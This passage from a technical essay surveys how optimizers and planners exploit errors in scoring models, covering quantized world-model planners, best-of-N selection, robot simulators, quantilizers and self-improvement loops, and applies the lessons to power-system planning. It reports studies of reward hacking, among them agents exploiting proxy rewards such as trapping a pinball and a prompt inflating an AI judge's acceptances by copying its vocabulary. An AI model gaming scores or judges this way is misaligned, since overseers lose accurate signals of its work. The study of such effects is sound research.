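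Song and Lee measured this drift on four tasks, two from Meta-World plus the running cheetah and PushT. Rounding to nearest caused favorable drift on all four, and at most 24% of it remained when they used random rounding with fresh draws. When they held the draws fixed for a control step or an episode, 70% to 130% of the drift returned on the three TD-MPC2 tasks, but only 1% returned on PushT. The planner exploited fixed draws on PushT only when they came from a small table of possible values, so a persistent error doesn't always cause drift.

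Redrawing helps because it averages the errors across rounds. If a sequence's score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $R$ rounds, the average error has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{R}$. That is 41% of $\sigma$ after six rounds, TD-MPC2's default, and 18% after 30. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in every round. This calculation is approximate because the real search changes its candidates from round to round, but Song and Lee's more detailed formulas closely matched 922,000 simulated searches.

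In three of the four tasks, exploitation and damage from rounding to nearest also grew with the number of candidates when the number of elites was held constant.

### Where redrawn rounding failed

Redrawn rounding needs several rounds of search to help. With a single MPPI round, it was no better than rounding to nearest, because the planner makes its whole choice with one set of errors. With 12 rounds, the loss was 0% to 11%, compared with 43% to 47% for rounding to nearest.

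On DMC, redrawn rounding removed at least half of the damage in only 5 of the 12 affected cells. At three bits, it increased the share of return that a simulated walker lost from 56.9% to 78.9%. Song and Lee then proposed that redrawing helps most where drift accounts for a large share of the error that the planner exploits. On new runs of the same 12 tasks, that share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the damage removed, but they haven't tested the rule on new tasks.

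The benefit of sharing the random draws was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how many candidates were nearly tied. They had predicted that sharing would help more when there were more near-ties, which seemed plausible because separate noise for each candidate can most easily reorder those with similar scores. The prediction may have failed because nearly tied sequences often lead to similar outcomes, so choosing the wrong one does little harm, but they did not test this.

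Improving rounding to nearest also removes much of the problem. When Song and Lee chose the range of allowed values more carefully, adding redrawn rounding helped further in 10 of 19 TD-MPC2 cells and one of three DINO-WM cells. With NVFP4, a 4-bit format that scales small blocks of numbers separately, rounding to nearest hurt performance on only 2 of 12 tasks. The method in *WM-Quant* (2026) limits how rounding errors build up over a prediction. It raised success on PushT by an average of 57 points for one 4-bit world model but did little for some versions of DINO-WM.

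The practical gain is also uncertain. On the GPU that Song and Lee used for most of their timing tests, their low-bit model predicted outcomes up to 3.3 times as fast as one with 32-bit numbers, but more slowly than a well-prepared 16-bit version. They did not run tests on physical robots.

### What this means for choosing among near-ties

Song and Lee randomized the model's error, but in every version the planner still executed the plan its search had chosen. Their results are good evidence that a search exploits errors that persist, but they don't show that a planner should pick at random among nearly tied plans.

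The remedy also works only if the error can be replaced. Song and Lee replaced a rounding rule that repeats the same error with one that is right on average. An energy planner can't do the same for a wrong turbine price, because adding fresh noise to the price doesn't correct it. The world models' own mistakes about physics also remained, since Song and Lee measured losses relative to the unrounded models. PyPSA-Eur perturbs prices once and then solves the problem exactly, which is closest to the single-round case, where redrawing brought no benefit.

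In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) directly tested random final choices. They executed every candidate from the last round of a CEM search and compared the top-scored one with a random one. They did this for a small search, with five rounds of 64 candidates, and a large one, with 30 rounds of 300. They measured success rates over 144 episodes with a world model called JEPA-WM.

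| Task and search | At least one candidate succeeds | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| Maze, large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| PushT, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| PushT, large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall, small | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall, large | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

After a large search, choosing a final candidate at random succeeds about as often as choosing the one with the best score. The candidates resemble one another after 30 rounds of selection by the same score, so they probably share many of the same errors. In the maze, 91.7% of the large searches found at least one working plan, but under either rule the planner executed a working plan only about three quarters of the time. After a small search, the candidates still differ a lot, and choosing at random lowers success by 15 to 26 percentage points. DINO-WM gave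 similar results.

### Which prediction errors change the plan

Energy planners can ignore a wrong wind price when two designs have the same amount of wind. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured a similar effect in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affect which action is best, and the other six are distractions. Wang and colleagues added noise to each group separately, so they could move error between the groups while keeping the total nearly constant.

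Two models had total errors that differed by about 1%, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one that had noise only in the distractions and 37% of the time with the other. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the six relevant numbers. Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm, because the planner rounds positions to whole grid cells. The errors that matter also depend on the task. Noise in a color signal was harmless until a second task used that color to mark the correct goal.

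Of the 55 models, 48 were accurate simulations with added noise. For the other seven, which were trained neural networks, neither measure reliably ranked the models by their planners' success. One network had small average errors but almost never predicted that the agent would pick up the key, so its planner never succeeded. Wang and colleagues also found that systematic errors were worse than random ones, because only random errors partly cancel across the branches of a search.

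An error that is the same for every candidate plan may still change which one the planner chooses if it affects the predicted outcomes used to calculate costs. Suppose the goal is at position 0, two plans would actually end at −1 and 2, and cost is the squared distance to the goal. The costs are 1 and 4, so the first plan is better. If the model shifts both predicted positions by −2, the costs become 9 and 0, and the planner wrongly chooses the second plan.

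Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated the part of the prediction error common to all candidate plans from the part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs improved the selected plans more than correcting only the common part. With another world model, correcting the common part helped more on two tasks, so the larger part of the error is sometimes also the more important one. These corrections used the true outcomes, which a real planner doesn't have. Min and colleagues also trained models to predict the differences between candidates better, but could not confirm that this improved planning.

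You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove that the loss from choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost is at most twice the largest error among the candidates. Using $e$ for model error, $x^*$ for the chosen plan and $x^\circ$ for the truly best one, a tighter version is

$$T(x^*) - T(x^\circ) \;\le\; e(x^\circ) - e(x^*)$$

The planner can choose a worse plan if the model understates that plan's cost or overstates the cost of the best one. You et al. write that only understatement matters, but their inequality also includes the error for the best plan. In their experiments, the usual prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.02 with success, compared with 0.62 for a measure of accuracy in the situations that the planner's candidate plans reach. However, they trained each type of model only three times per task.

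Planning can also fail because the search never finds a good plan that the model would have preferred. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished these search failures from scoring failures by having the model score a plan that they knew would work. In 17 of 20 failures on PushT, DINO-WM gave the working plan a better score than every recorded candidate, so a larger search might have helped. In all 67 failures on Meta-World, at least one candidate scored as well as the working plan or better, so the scoring was at fault. Making the search four times as large raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Meta-World they fell from 45 to 43 out of 112. When Jia and colleagues stored the PushT model's numbers with fewer bits, most of its failures became scoring failures too.

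When the model's scores were unreliable, averaging the candidate plans worked better than choosing the one with the best score. For each of 168 new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 similar segments from recorded demonstrations. A random segment solved 45% of the tasks, and the segment that the model ranked first solved 50% to 52%. Averaging all 30 segments, without using the model, solved 76%, but only 8% when the information about where the robot's hand should end up was removed.

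Averaging solved only 3 of 64 tasks on Wall because the demonstrations passed through the door at different times. A search that started from the demonstrations solved 59. In a linear planning model, the average of feasible designs is always feasible, but on-or-off decisions can make averaging fail as it did at the door.

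## Experiments with selection by an imperfect scoring model

Best-of-N selection scores N independent answers from a language model and returns the top one. Robot planners build each round of candidates from the winners of the previous round, but best-of-N has no such feedback, so it is easier to see the effect of choosing by a flawed score alone. Researchers check the chosen answer against a known solution, or score it with a better model and treat that score as the true one.

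The score has no influence when there is only one candidate, but with 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the scoring model's ranking nearly half the time ($1 - 0.99^{64} = 47\%$). Gui and colleagues point out that a defect confined to that 1% can do a lot of damage while barely changing the model's average accuracy.

### How quality changes as N grows

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give an example that can be solved exactly. Let $u$ be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let its true quality be proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. Quality then rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. As a share of the highest possible quality, the expected quality of the best of N is

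$$\frac{N}{0.0294\,(N+12)(N+13)}$$

| Candidates | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 12 or 13 | 68% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

Soft selection from an unlimited pool reaches 67% at its best temperature. That is far better than picking the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates, but no better than picking the top-scoring of 12. In this example, randomizing only makes up for the loss from generating too many candidates.

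The quality of the chosen answer does not always rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that more candidates do no harm if the scoring model overrates every answer by the same amount. Khalaf and colleagues also describe cases where quality falls from the start, or falls first and rises later. They state that the curve of quality against number of candidates changes direction at most once, which is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve changes direction no more often than answer quality does along the scoring model's ranking. If answers are good at the 90th percentile, bad at the 99th and good again at the very top, the curve can change direction twice.

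Khalaf and colleagues then tested trained scoring models. They treated the scores of an established model, AlpacaRM, as the truth and trained small models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of answers that AlpacaRM had ranked. In half of the setups, they added random errors to 25% of the labels. Each small model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Quality more often rose and then fell as the number of candidates, N, grew when the labels had errors or there was less training data. Soft selection with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak quality of best-of-N and stayed close to it as N grew. For some scoring models, quality fell as soon as a second candidate was added, and the best rule was to ignore the score and pick at random.

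Choosing the temperature for soft selection requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known. The same sample could be used to choose a cap on N for best-of-N, so soft selection has to be compared with capping N. Gui and colleagues made that comparison for 13 scoring models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. They tuned both methods on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Compared with always taking the best of 32, capping N raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points on average, and soft selection raised it by 0.68. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

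Most of the 65 combinations of model and task needed neither the cap nor soft selection. The four top-scored answers were worse on average than all 32 in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In those six, the cap and soft selection each gained about 9 points. With one of these scoring models, correctness fell 17 points between N = 1 and N = 32. Another ranked pairs of programs correctly only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance.

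The results also depended on which model wrote the candidates. For one scoring model, the four top-scored programs were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. A scoring model's performance on one set of candidates may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on another.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

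In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) could control the scoring error exactly. A fixed model proposes up to 75 short movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulator predicts the result of each movement over five time steps and scores it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The arm carries out the highest-scoring movement, and the process repeats. The researchers put errors only into the scoring simulator, so they knew what every chosen movement would really do.

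The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each. Picking one movement without scoring led to safe completion in 43.8% of runs and a safety violation in 10.3%. The table shows the results with 75 candidates and, for soft selection, uses the setting the researchers highlighted for each kind of error.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
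|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | not tested | 4.5% | not tested |
| Random 10 cm errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Soft selection appears to help, but the evidence is weak. With 600 runs per setting, a gain of four points is only about one and a half standard errors, and the table shows the most favorable of the four settings tried. Soft selection with two of the faulty simulators also did better than taking the top score with a perfect one, which correcting for simulator error cannot explain by itself. Chance may be part of the reason. The score may be another part, because it covers only the next five steps and is imperfect even when the simulator is right.

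Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation. The best setting differed by a factor of eight between the kinds of error, and the one that worked best for the weak arm was barely random. A candidate ahead by one typical spread in scores was about nine million ($e^{16}$) times as likely to be chosen as the one behind it, so chance mattered only among candidates with almost identical scores. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of scoring.

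Some tasks went much worse than the averages over all tasks suggest. When the robot had to place a frying pan, safe completion was near zero with random position errors, compared with 100% with a perfect simulator. When it had to hand over a soda can, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only ten runs.

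A safety filter based on the same simulator did not solve the problem. The researchers discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, then chose the remaining candidate with the best task score. With position errors, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more movements that are dangerous but look safe, and no rule that relies only on the simulator's predictions can identify them. The formal check on an AI planner has the same weakness if its world model is wrong.

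### The first quantilizer experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent received a proxy reward that differed from what the experimenter wanted.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the experimenter wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball |

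An agent trained to maximize the proxy exploited it every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned only from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, and they beat this agent in all three tasks.

Imitating all the demonstrations was harder to beat. In Hopper, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% of demonstrations did clearly better than imitation, but those that kept more hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, so it did not predict where quantilizers would do best. The experiments were also only an approximate test of the rule, because Carey trained neural networks to imitate the selected demonstrations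 instead of drawing one of them at random.

For a planner, imitation would mean building an ordinary design by experienced engineers. Carey's results suggest that a quantilizer should have to beat both that option and the exact optimizer.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Soft selection treats a high score with suspicion no matter which answer received it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify the answers whose scores deserve suspicion. They train a small network to reproduce the scoring model's internal signals on typical answers. On an unusual answer the network makes larger mistakes, and the size of the mistake serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

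$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \text{unfamiliarity}$$

The system then returns the answer with the highest adjusted score, without randomizing. Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512.

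| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Adjusted score | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On all three sets, the adjusted score beat the ordinary score even at the N where the ordinary score did best. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned soft selection only matched the ordinary score's peak. The penalty can do better because it adds information about which scores to trust. Results were also not very sensitive to the penalty's strength. In a separate GSM8K test, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty and between 79.8% and 81.0% at the three highest strengths.

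Familiarity alone did best on the two harder sets, which shows how poor the score was there. But part of the gain may come from recognizing answers in the expected format. In the example that Yu and colleagues examine, the rejected answer was wrong and also lacked the required format for the final result.

The method relies on familiar answers usually being acceptable. They usually are when a language model already solves many of the problems, but a power system that must stop burning coal and gas will be unfamiliar whichever design the planner picks. A penalty based on existing grids could mainly favor designs with large conventional plants. A more useful penalty would apply only among designs that meet the emissions target, and only to the parts whose costs are poorly known.

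### Numerical errors and close scores

Engineers often round the numbers in scoring models to four bits, as they do with world models. This changes each score slightly. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured how often the rounding changes which of two answers a model prefers. They tested eight scoring models and four rounding methods on standard benchmark pairs, and between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions flipped.

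The flips can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. For one model with about a billion parameters, 119 of 2,985 decisions changed. Sixty became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

If rounding changes the difference between two scores by a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, a decision with an original margin $m$ flips with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

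The formula gives a flip probability of 50% for an exact tie, 16% when the margin equals $\sigma$, and 2.3% when it is $2\sigma$. In every combination of model and rounding method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. This is partly because an error can reverse a decision only if it is larger than the margin. But in all 30 combinations, the formula also predicted somewhat more flips than occurred, so unusually large errors were not common. The formula failed for some language models that compare two answers directly. One reversed 37.6% of its decisions, against a predicted 23.6%, because many flips had margins of three to five $\sigma$.

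Most flips between ordinary candidates did little harm. Shewale and colleagues used the billion-parameter model to select among 64 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, with and without rounding. The selected text differed for 50% of the problems, partly because of exact ties, but the final answer differed for only 4.5%. The difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, two solver settings can give energy modelers different maps at the same cost, though the choice between maps matters more to people who live near a planned turbine.

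The result was different when another language model had written wrong answers designed to persuade. One crude rounding method made 146 decisions by small scoring models worse and 54 better, but another method made a second family of models harder to fool. Still, close scores are less reassuring when a process tends to raise the scores of bad candidates, as happens when a planner searches against its own cost model.

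### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Selection noise can also build up over many decisions. Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions, testing each change on a few questions and keeping it if the score rises. Hu and Tang (2026) studied such loops with Qwen language models in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

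After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. A loop that tests on few questions will often accept a harmful one because of luck. If errors are independent and normal, it should accept a change only when the measured gain exceeds

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a rewrite, $s$ is the standard deviation of those effects and $e$ is that of the measurement error. Suppose that the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 3 points, $s$ is also 3 points, and a rewrite changes whether the answer is right on one question in ten. With 16 test questions, $e$ is about 8 points and the loop should demand a measured gain of 21 points. With 256 questions, 1.3 points is enough.

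Hu and Tang fixed their main hypotheses before running the loops, then tested four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. When the loop used 16 questions to score instructions, its score for the final instruction was 13 to 20 points higher than that instruction's accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also produced better instructions for classifying questions, raising the smaller model's real gain from 14 to 24 points. It made no clear difference in school mathematics.

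They compared keeping any measured improvement with three stricter rules, and none of the three did better over whole runs:

- A threshold calibrated on a pilot run, in the spirit of the formula above, ended 2.1 points lower on average with 16 questions.
- Choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower. Neither of these two differences was statistically clear.
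- Requiring a statistically significant gain ended 7 to 12 points lower in question classification, because it rejected many real improvements.

The formula assumes new test questions each time, but these loops reused the same ones. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later versions have to beat it. This may already make the simple rule cautious, although Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. All four rules pick the version that looks best and differ only in when they accept it, so the study does not test choosing randomly among nearly equal versions.

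A fresh test corrects the forecast with little extra work. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But a fresh test does not correct a persistent error in the judge. In a case Wahi describes, a new prompt raised the share of explanations an AI judge accepted from 23% to 80% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no better at finding defects.

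### From test questions to power systems

An exact optimizer searches much more thoroughly than any of these systems. The largest pool among them had 12,600 answers per prompt, and even the best of a million random draws can fall well short of the design a solver finds.

The candidates are also generated differently. In best-of-N, the language model writes its answers without seeing the score, so a random pick returns an ordinary answer. If an optimizer produced every power system design on the list, a random pick returns another optimized design, possibly with the same error. The experiments are therefore more relevant to choosing among engineers' proposals than to drawing from a solver's near-optimal set.

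The larger obstacle is that every successful remedy here needed known answers to show that it worked, and usually to tune it as well. A planner may wait decades to learn the true cost of even the one design that gets built. Past outcomes can't show which temperature would have been best for fully renewable grids.

A more detailed model can stand in for the truth when checking for errors that it does not share with the coarse model, much as AlpacaRM did for Khalaf and colleagues. A planner could calculate the cost of a few hundred designs in both models and check whether the detailed cost keeps falling as the coarse cost falls. If the detailed cost starts to rise among the 2% of designs that are cheapest in the coarse model, the planner has a reason to stop the search earlier or choose more softly, and some idea of how much. The designs should come from the same procedure that will produce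 the final plan, given how much the source of the candidates mattered in Gui and colleagues' tests. Weather years that the optimizer never used can serve the same purpose as Hu and Tang's unused questions.

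## Other ways to choose among near-ties

A random draw doesn't use anything the planner knows about the model's errors. Planners usually know something, such as which prices come from a single supplier or which parts of the grid a slower model represents better. Shrinkage, re-evaluation and robust optimization all use this knowledge. A planner can also settle near-ties by applying a second objective or averaging the candidates.

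### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Shrinkage moves each cost estimate toward a prior mean, the cost the planner would expect before running the model. It uses the earlier formula for $E[T \mid M]$, but with a separate error for each design, so less reliable estimates move further.

*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's recommendation to rank options by such adjusted values. The table gives an example with three invented designs, whose true costs are assumed to have a standard deviation of 1% of total cost. Costs are relative to an average design.

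| Design | Modeled cost | Typical error | Adjusted cost | Chance that it is truly at least 2% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly new technology | −5.0% | 3% | −0.5% | 6% |
| Mixed | −3.0% | 1% | −1.5% | 24% |
| Mostly familiar technology | −2.0% | 0.5% | −1.6% | 19% |

Shrinkage reverses the order. If the typical error were 1% for all three, the adjusted costs would be −2.5%, −1.5% and −1.0%, which keeps the original order. Equal error variances leave the choice unchanged, as in the earlier normal model.

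Gu and Koenker (2023) prove in *Invidious Comparisons* that when variances are equal, several other sensible criteria also produce the same ranking. When variances are unequal, the ranking can depend on the planner's goal. For example, the familiar design has the lowest expected cost in the table, but the mixed one is more likely to be at least 2% cheaper than average.

They also describe a 1950 result by the statistician R. R. Bahadur that counts against lotteries. When estimates are normal with equal variances, the best impartial rule is to choose the top estimate alone. Spreading the choice over several options because a test can't distinguish them is never better on average and sometimes worse. But when errors are as large as the true differences, even the best rule is wrong about slightly more than half of the options it puts in the top 10%.

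A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the adjustment itself depends on estimates. In the example, lowering the prior mean by just over a third of a percentage point puts the mixed design first. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that shrinkage worked best when the prior was right, but overcorrected more the further the true effects were from the assumed mean. In practice, the adjustment can be a rough judgment. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programs by 0.13, partly because the original result might not replicate.

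Some people use shrinkage only to correct the forecast. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran eight rounds of tests on the instructions for a mental-health chatbot. In each round, they chose the version, new or current, with the highest measured share of users returning the next day. Chaining the measured gains gave a total gain of 29.4%, which shrinkage reduced to 13.2%. Across the whole product, that share rose by 13.7% over the same period, though other changes to the app may have contributed.

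A planning model has too many designs to adjust one by one, so the planner can instead shrink equipment prices and then run an ordinary solver. This guards against errors whose typical size the planner knows, but it does little to correct a mistake in a trusted estimate. For an estimate with a typical error of 0.5%, the formula leaves 80% of the mistake uncorrected.

### Re-evaluating a set of finalists

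Re-evaluating the finalists in a finer model can catch any of the coarse model's errors that the finer one doesn't share, but the planner has to decide how many finalists to keep.

**Ordinal optimization**, which the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues introduced in 1992, is a theory of how to make that decision. Its goal is to choose finalists that include at least one of the truly best few percent of designs, rather than to find the single best one. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, simulated this for 1,000 designs. The table uses their fitted formulas to show how many finalists are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of the true top 50 when the range of errors is twice as wide as the range of true costs.

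| Distribution of true costs | Finalists needed |
|---|---|
| Few good designs, many bad ones | 11 |
| Evenly spread | 28 |
| Many good designs | 47 |
| Any, with finalists picked blindly | 59 |

A near-optimal set has many good designs, so the coarse ranking does not separate them well and the list of finalists has to be long. But missing the top 50 does little harm when many other designs are almost as good.

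Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2019), in *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model*, give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the errors. If each error is independent of true cost and of the other errors, the chance that $m$ finalists include a design from the best fraction $a$ is at least

$$1-(1-a)^m$$

To have a 95% chance that at least one finalist is among the best 5% of plans, 59 finalists are enough. For the best 1%, 299 are enough. The bound is the chance of success with $m$ random picks, so a model that picks better than chance can only improve on it.

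In one of Lau and Ho's examples, a single server moves between ten queues, and the task is to choose how many jobs it handles at each stop. They ran short simulations of 1,000 policies, stopping after 161 arrivals, about 1% of the full length. The 65 policies they kept included six of the true top 20. The best policy was one of those six, but it ranked only 59th in the short simulations. The policy that ranked first in the short simulations was not in the true top 20.

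*BOOST* (Chehade and Karaki, 2025) applied the method to a microgrid, a small local power system. It screened 90 combinations of battery and solar capacity with a linear model, then re-evaluated 18 of them with a model in which the diesel generator must either be off or run above a minimum output. This took 82 seconds, while evaluating all 100 possible combinations accurately took 170. But the two models ranked the designs almost identically on the synthetic data, so the second stage corrected nothing and the method only saved time.

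When the coarse model only leaves out constraints, the planner can decide when to stop re-evaluating designs without using probabilities. Viens and colleagues prove for a power network that every plan within a cost limit in the detailed model is also within that limit when constraints are removed. The planner can therefore re-evaluate designs in order of increasing coarse-model cost and stop once the next design's coarse-model cost exceeds the lowest detailed-model cost found so far, because no remaining design can be cheaper in the detailed model.

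The probability guarantees can easily fail because planning errors are rarely independent. If one missing constraint makes 200 similar designs look cheap, they can fill all 59 finalist places. Choosing finalists from several distinct groups of designs reduces this risk.

### Adding a second objective

Minimizing a second objective under a cap on cost produced the least-wind design in the small power system. A planner who wants to build as few power lines as possible can minimize their total length, $S$, in the same way.

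The planner needs a second goal that the model can calculate. When the model can't calculate it, Viens and colleagues suggest having another simulator or a regulator rank a list of alternatives. If cost and the second goal are both linear, the list only needs to contain the corners of the near-optimal set, because one of them is always the best.

A second objective makes the solver's choice less arbitrary. The planner can explain the result, and a different algorithm should give the same value of $S$. If exact ties remain, the planner may need a third objective to break them.

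This method does not guard against errors in cost, because the cap still admits designs whose costs the model underestimates. It also lets the solver exploit errors in the measure of length. Suppose a coarse model counts lines between regions but not lines within them. One design needs 4,000 km between regions and 500 km within them, while another needs 3,000 km and 2,500 km. The solver chooses the second design, which looks 1,000 km shorter but is 1,000 km longer. A tighter slack limits how much money can be spent on such a mistake, but not how wrong the measure of length may be.

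### Building the average design

Instead of drawing one of several near-optimal designs, a planner can average their capacities. In a convex model, such as a linear program, the average $\bar{x}$ of designs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ satisfies

$$M(\bar{x}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n M(x_i)$$

The right-hand side is the expected modeled cost of drawing one of the designs at random, so the average design never has a higher modeled cost than that. If the true cost $T$ is also convex, the same inequality holds for $T$, and the average design's true cost is no higher than the expected true cost of a random draw, whatever the model's errors. Wrong prices don't prevent this, since a linear model remains linear when its prices are corrected.

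How much the average design saves over a random draw depends on the shape of the near-optimal set. At a corner where cost rises linearly, the average design costs as much as a typical draw. In a symmetric bowl with 50 capacities, a uniform draw uses 96% of the slack and the average uses none, because the center of the bowl is the cheapest design. But choosing the average then returns the planner to the exact optimum, along with any error there.

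Averaging requires only a sample of good designs, not an estimate of the errors. It dilutes mistakes that affect a few of the designs and guards against extreme ones, but a mistake that all the designs share remains in the average.

The inequality can fail when investments are all-or-nothing. Suppose two designs differ only in how they cover windless weeks: one has a 1,000 MW undersea cable and the other a 1,000 MW hydrogen plant. Each option has a fixed cost of 80 million a year plus 20,000 per MW, so either design costs 100 million a year. The average of the two designs has 500 MW of each option and includes both fixed costs, so it costs 180 million. Choosing one of the two designs by coin flip would cost 100 million.

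If cables come only in units of 1,000 MW, the planner cannot build the average. Building both the cable and the hydrogen plant in full costs 200 million, and building neither leaves no backup. The planner could limit the averaging to designs that make the same all-or-nothing choices, but would still have to choose between the cable and the hydrogen plant.

### Preparing for the worst case

**Robust optimization** replaces the model's single set of prices with an uncertainty set $U$, which contains every combination of prices that the planner wants to guard against. It chooses the design whose cost is lowest under the worst combination:

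$$\min_x \; \max_{u \in U} \; M(x,u)$$

The two storage designs from the earlier example both have 100 GW of wind. Design A has 20 GW of batteries, and design B has 9 GW of hydrogen storage. A third design has half of A's batteries and half of B's hydrogen storage. The table shows costs in billions of euros a year.

| | A | B | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prices | 10.600 | 10.620 | 10.610 |
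| Worst case, both storage prices up to 10% higher | 10.760 | 10.782 | 10.771 |
| Worst case, only one of them up to 10% higher | 10.760 | 10.782 | 10.691 |

If both prices can rise together, the worst case for every design is that both are 10% higher. Robust optimization is then the same as ordinary optimization with higher prices, and it chooses A by a narrow margin. If only one price can rise, the mixed design has the lowest worst-case cost, by 69 million, because using two kinds of storage limits the increase.

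The method needs limits on the errors but not their probabilities. As long as the true errors fall within those limits and the model is otherwise correct, the chosen design will cost no more than its calculated worst case. The penalty on unfamiliar answers in the best-of-N experiments was a related kind of pessimism.

The solver can still exploit errors outside the set. Suppose connecting two kinds of storage instead of one costs another 100 million a year, which the model leaves out. The mixed design's true worst case is then 10.791 billion, and A would have been the better choice. Widening the price ranges does not help, because no combination of storage prices includes the missing connection cost.

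### Making the choice hard to steer

Someone who knows how these methods work can often change the result with small adjustments. Suppose a developer's design costs 0.1% more than the cheapest one. Under exact optimization, the developer can win by lowering the design's estimated cost by 0.2%, which nobody is likely to notice. With shrinkage, the developer could argue that the design's estimate is more reliable than the others. With robust optimization, the developer could argue for a narrower range of prices.

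A uniform draw from 100 designs within a slack of 1% removes most of this influence. The developer's design has a 1% chance of being chosen both before and after the adjustment. An adjustment helps only a design just outside the slack, by raising its chance from zero to about 1%. Soft selection offers less protection. At a temperature of 0.05% of cost, an adjustment of 0.2% multiplies a design's odds by $e^4$, or about 55.

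Averaging has some of the same advantage, since changing one design in 100 moves the average by only a hundredth of the change. But a planner can't average a cable route with a hydrogen plant. For indivisible choices like these, only a random draw keeps small adjustments from deciding the outcome. (The relaxed pricing rule in electricity markets takes another approach, which is to reduce how much anyone earns by steering the choice.)

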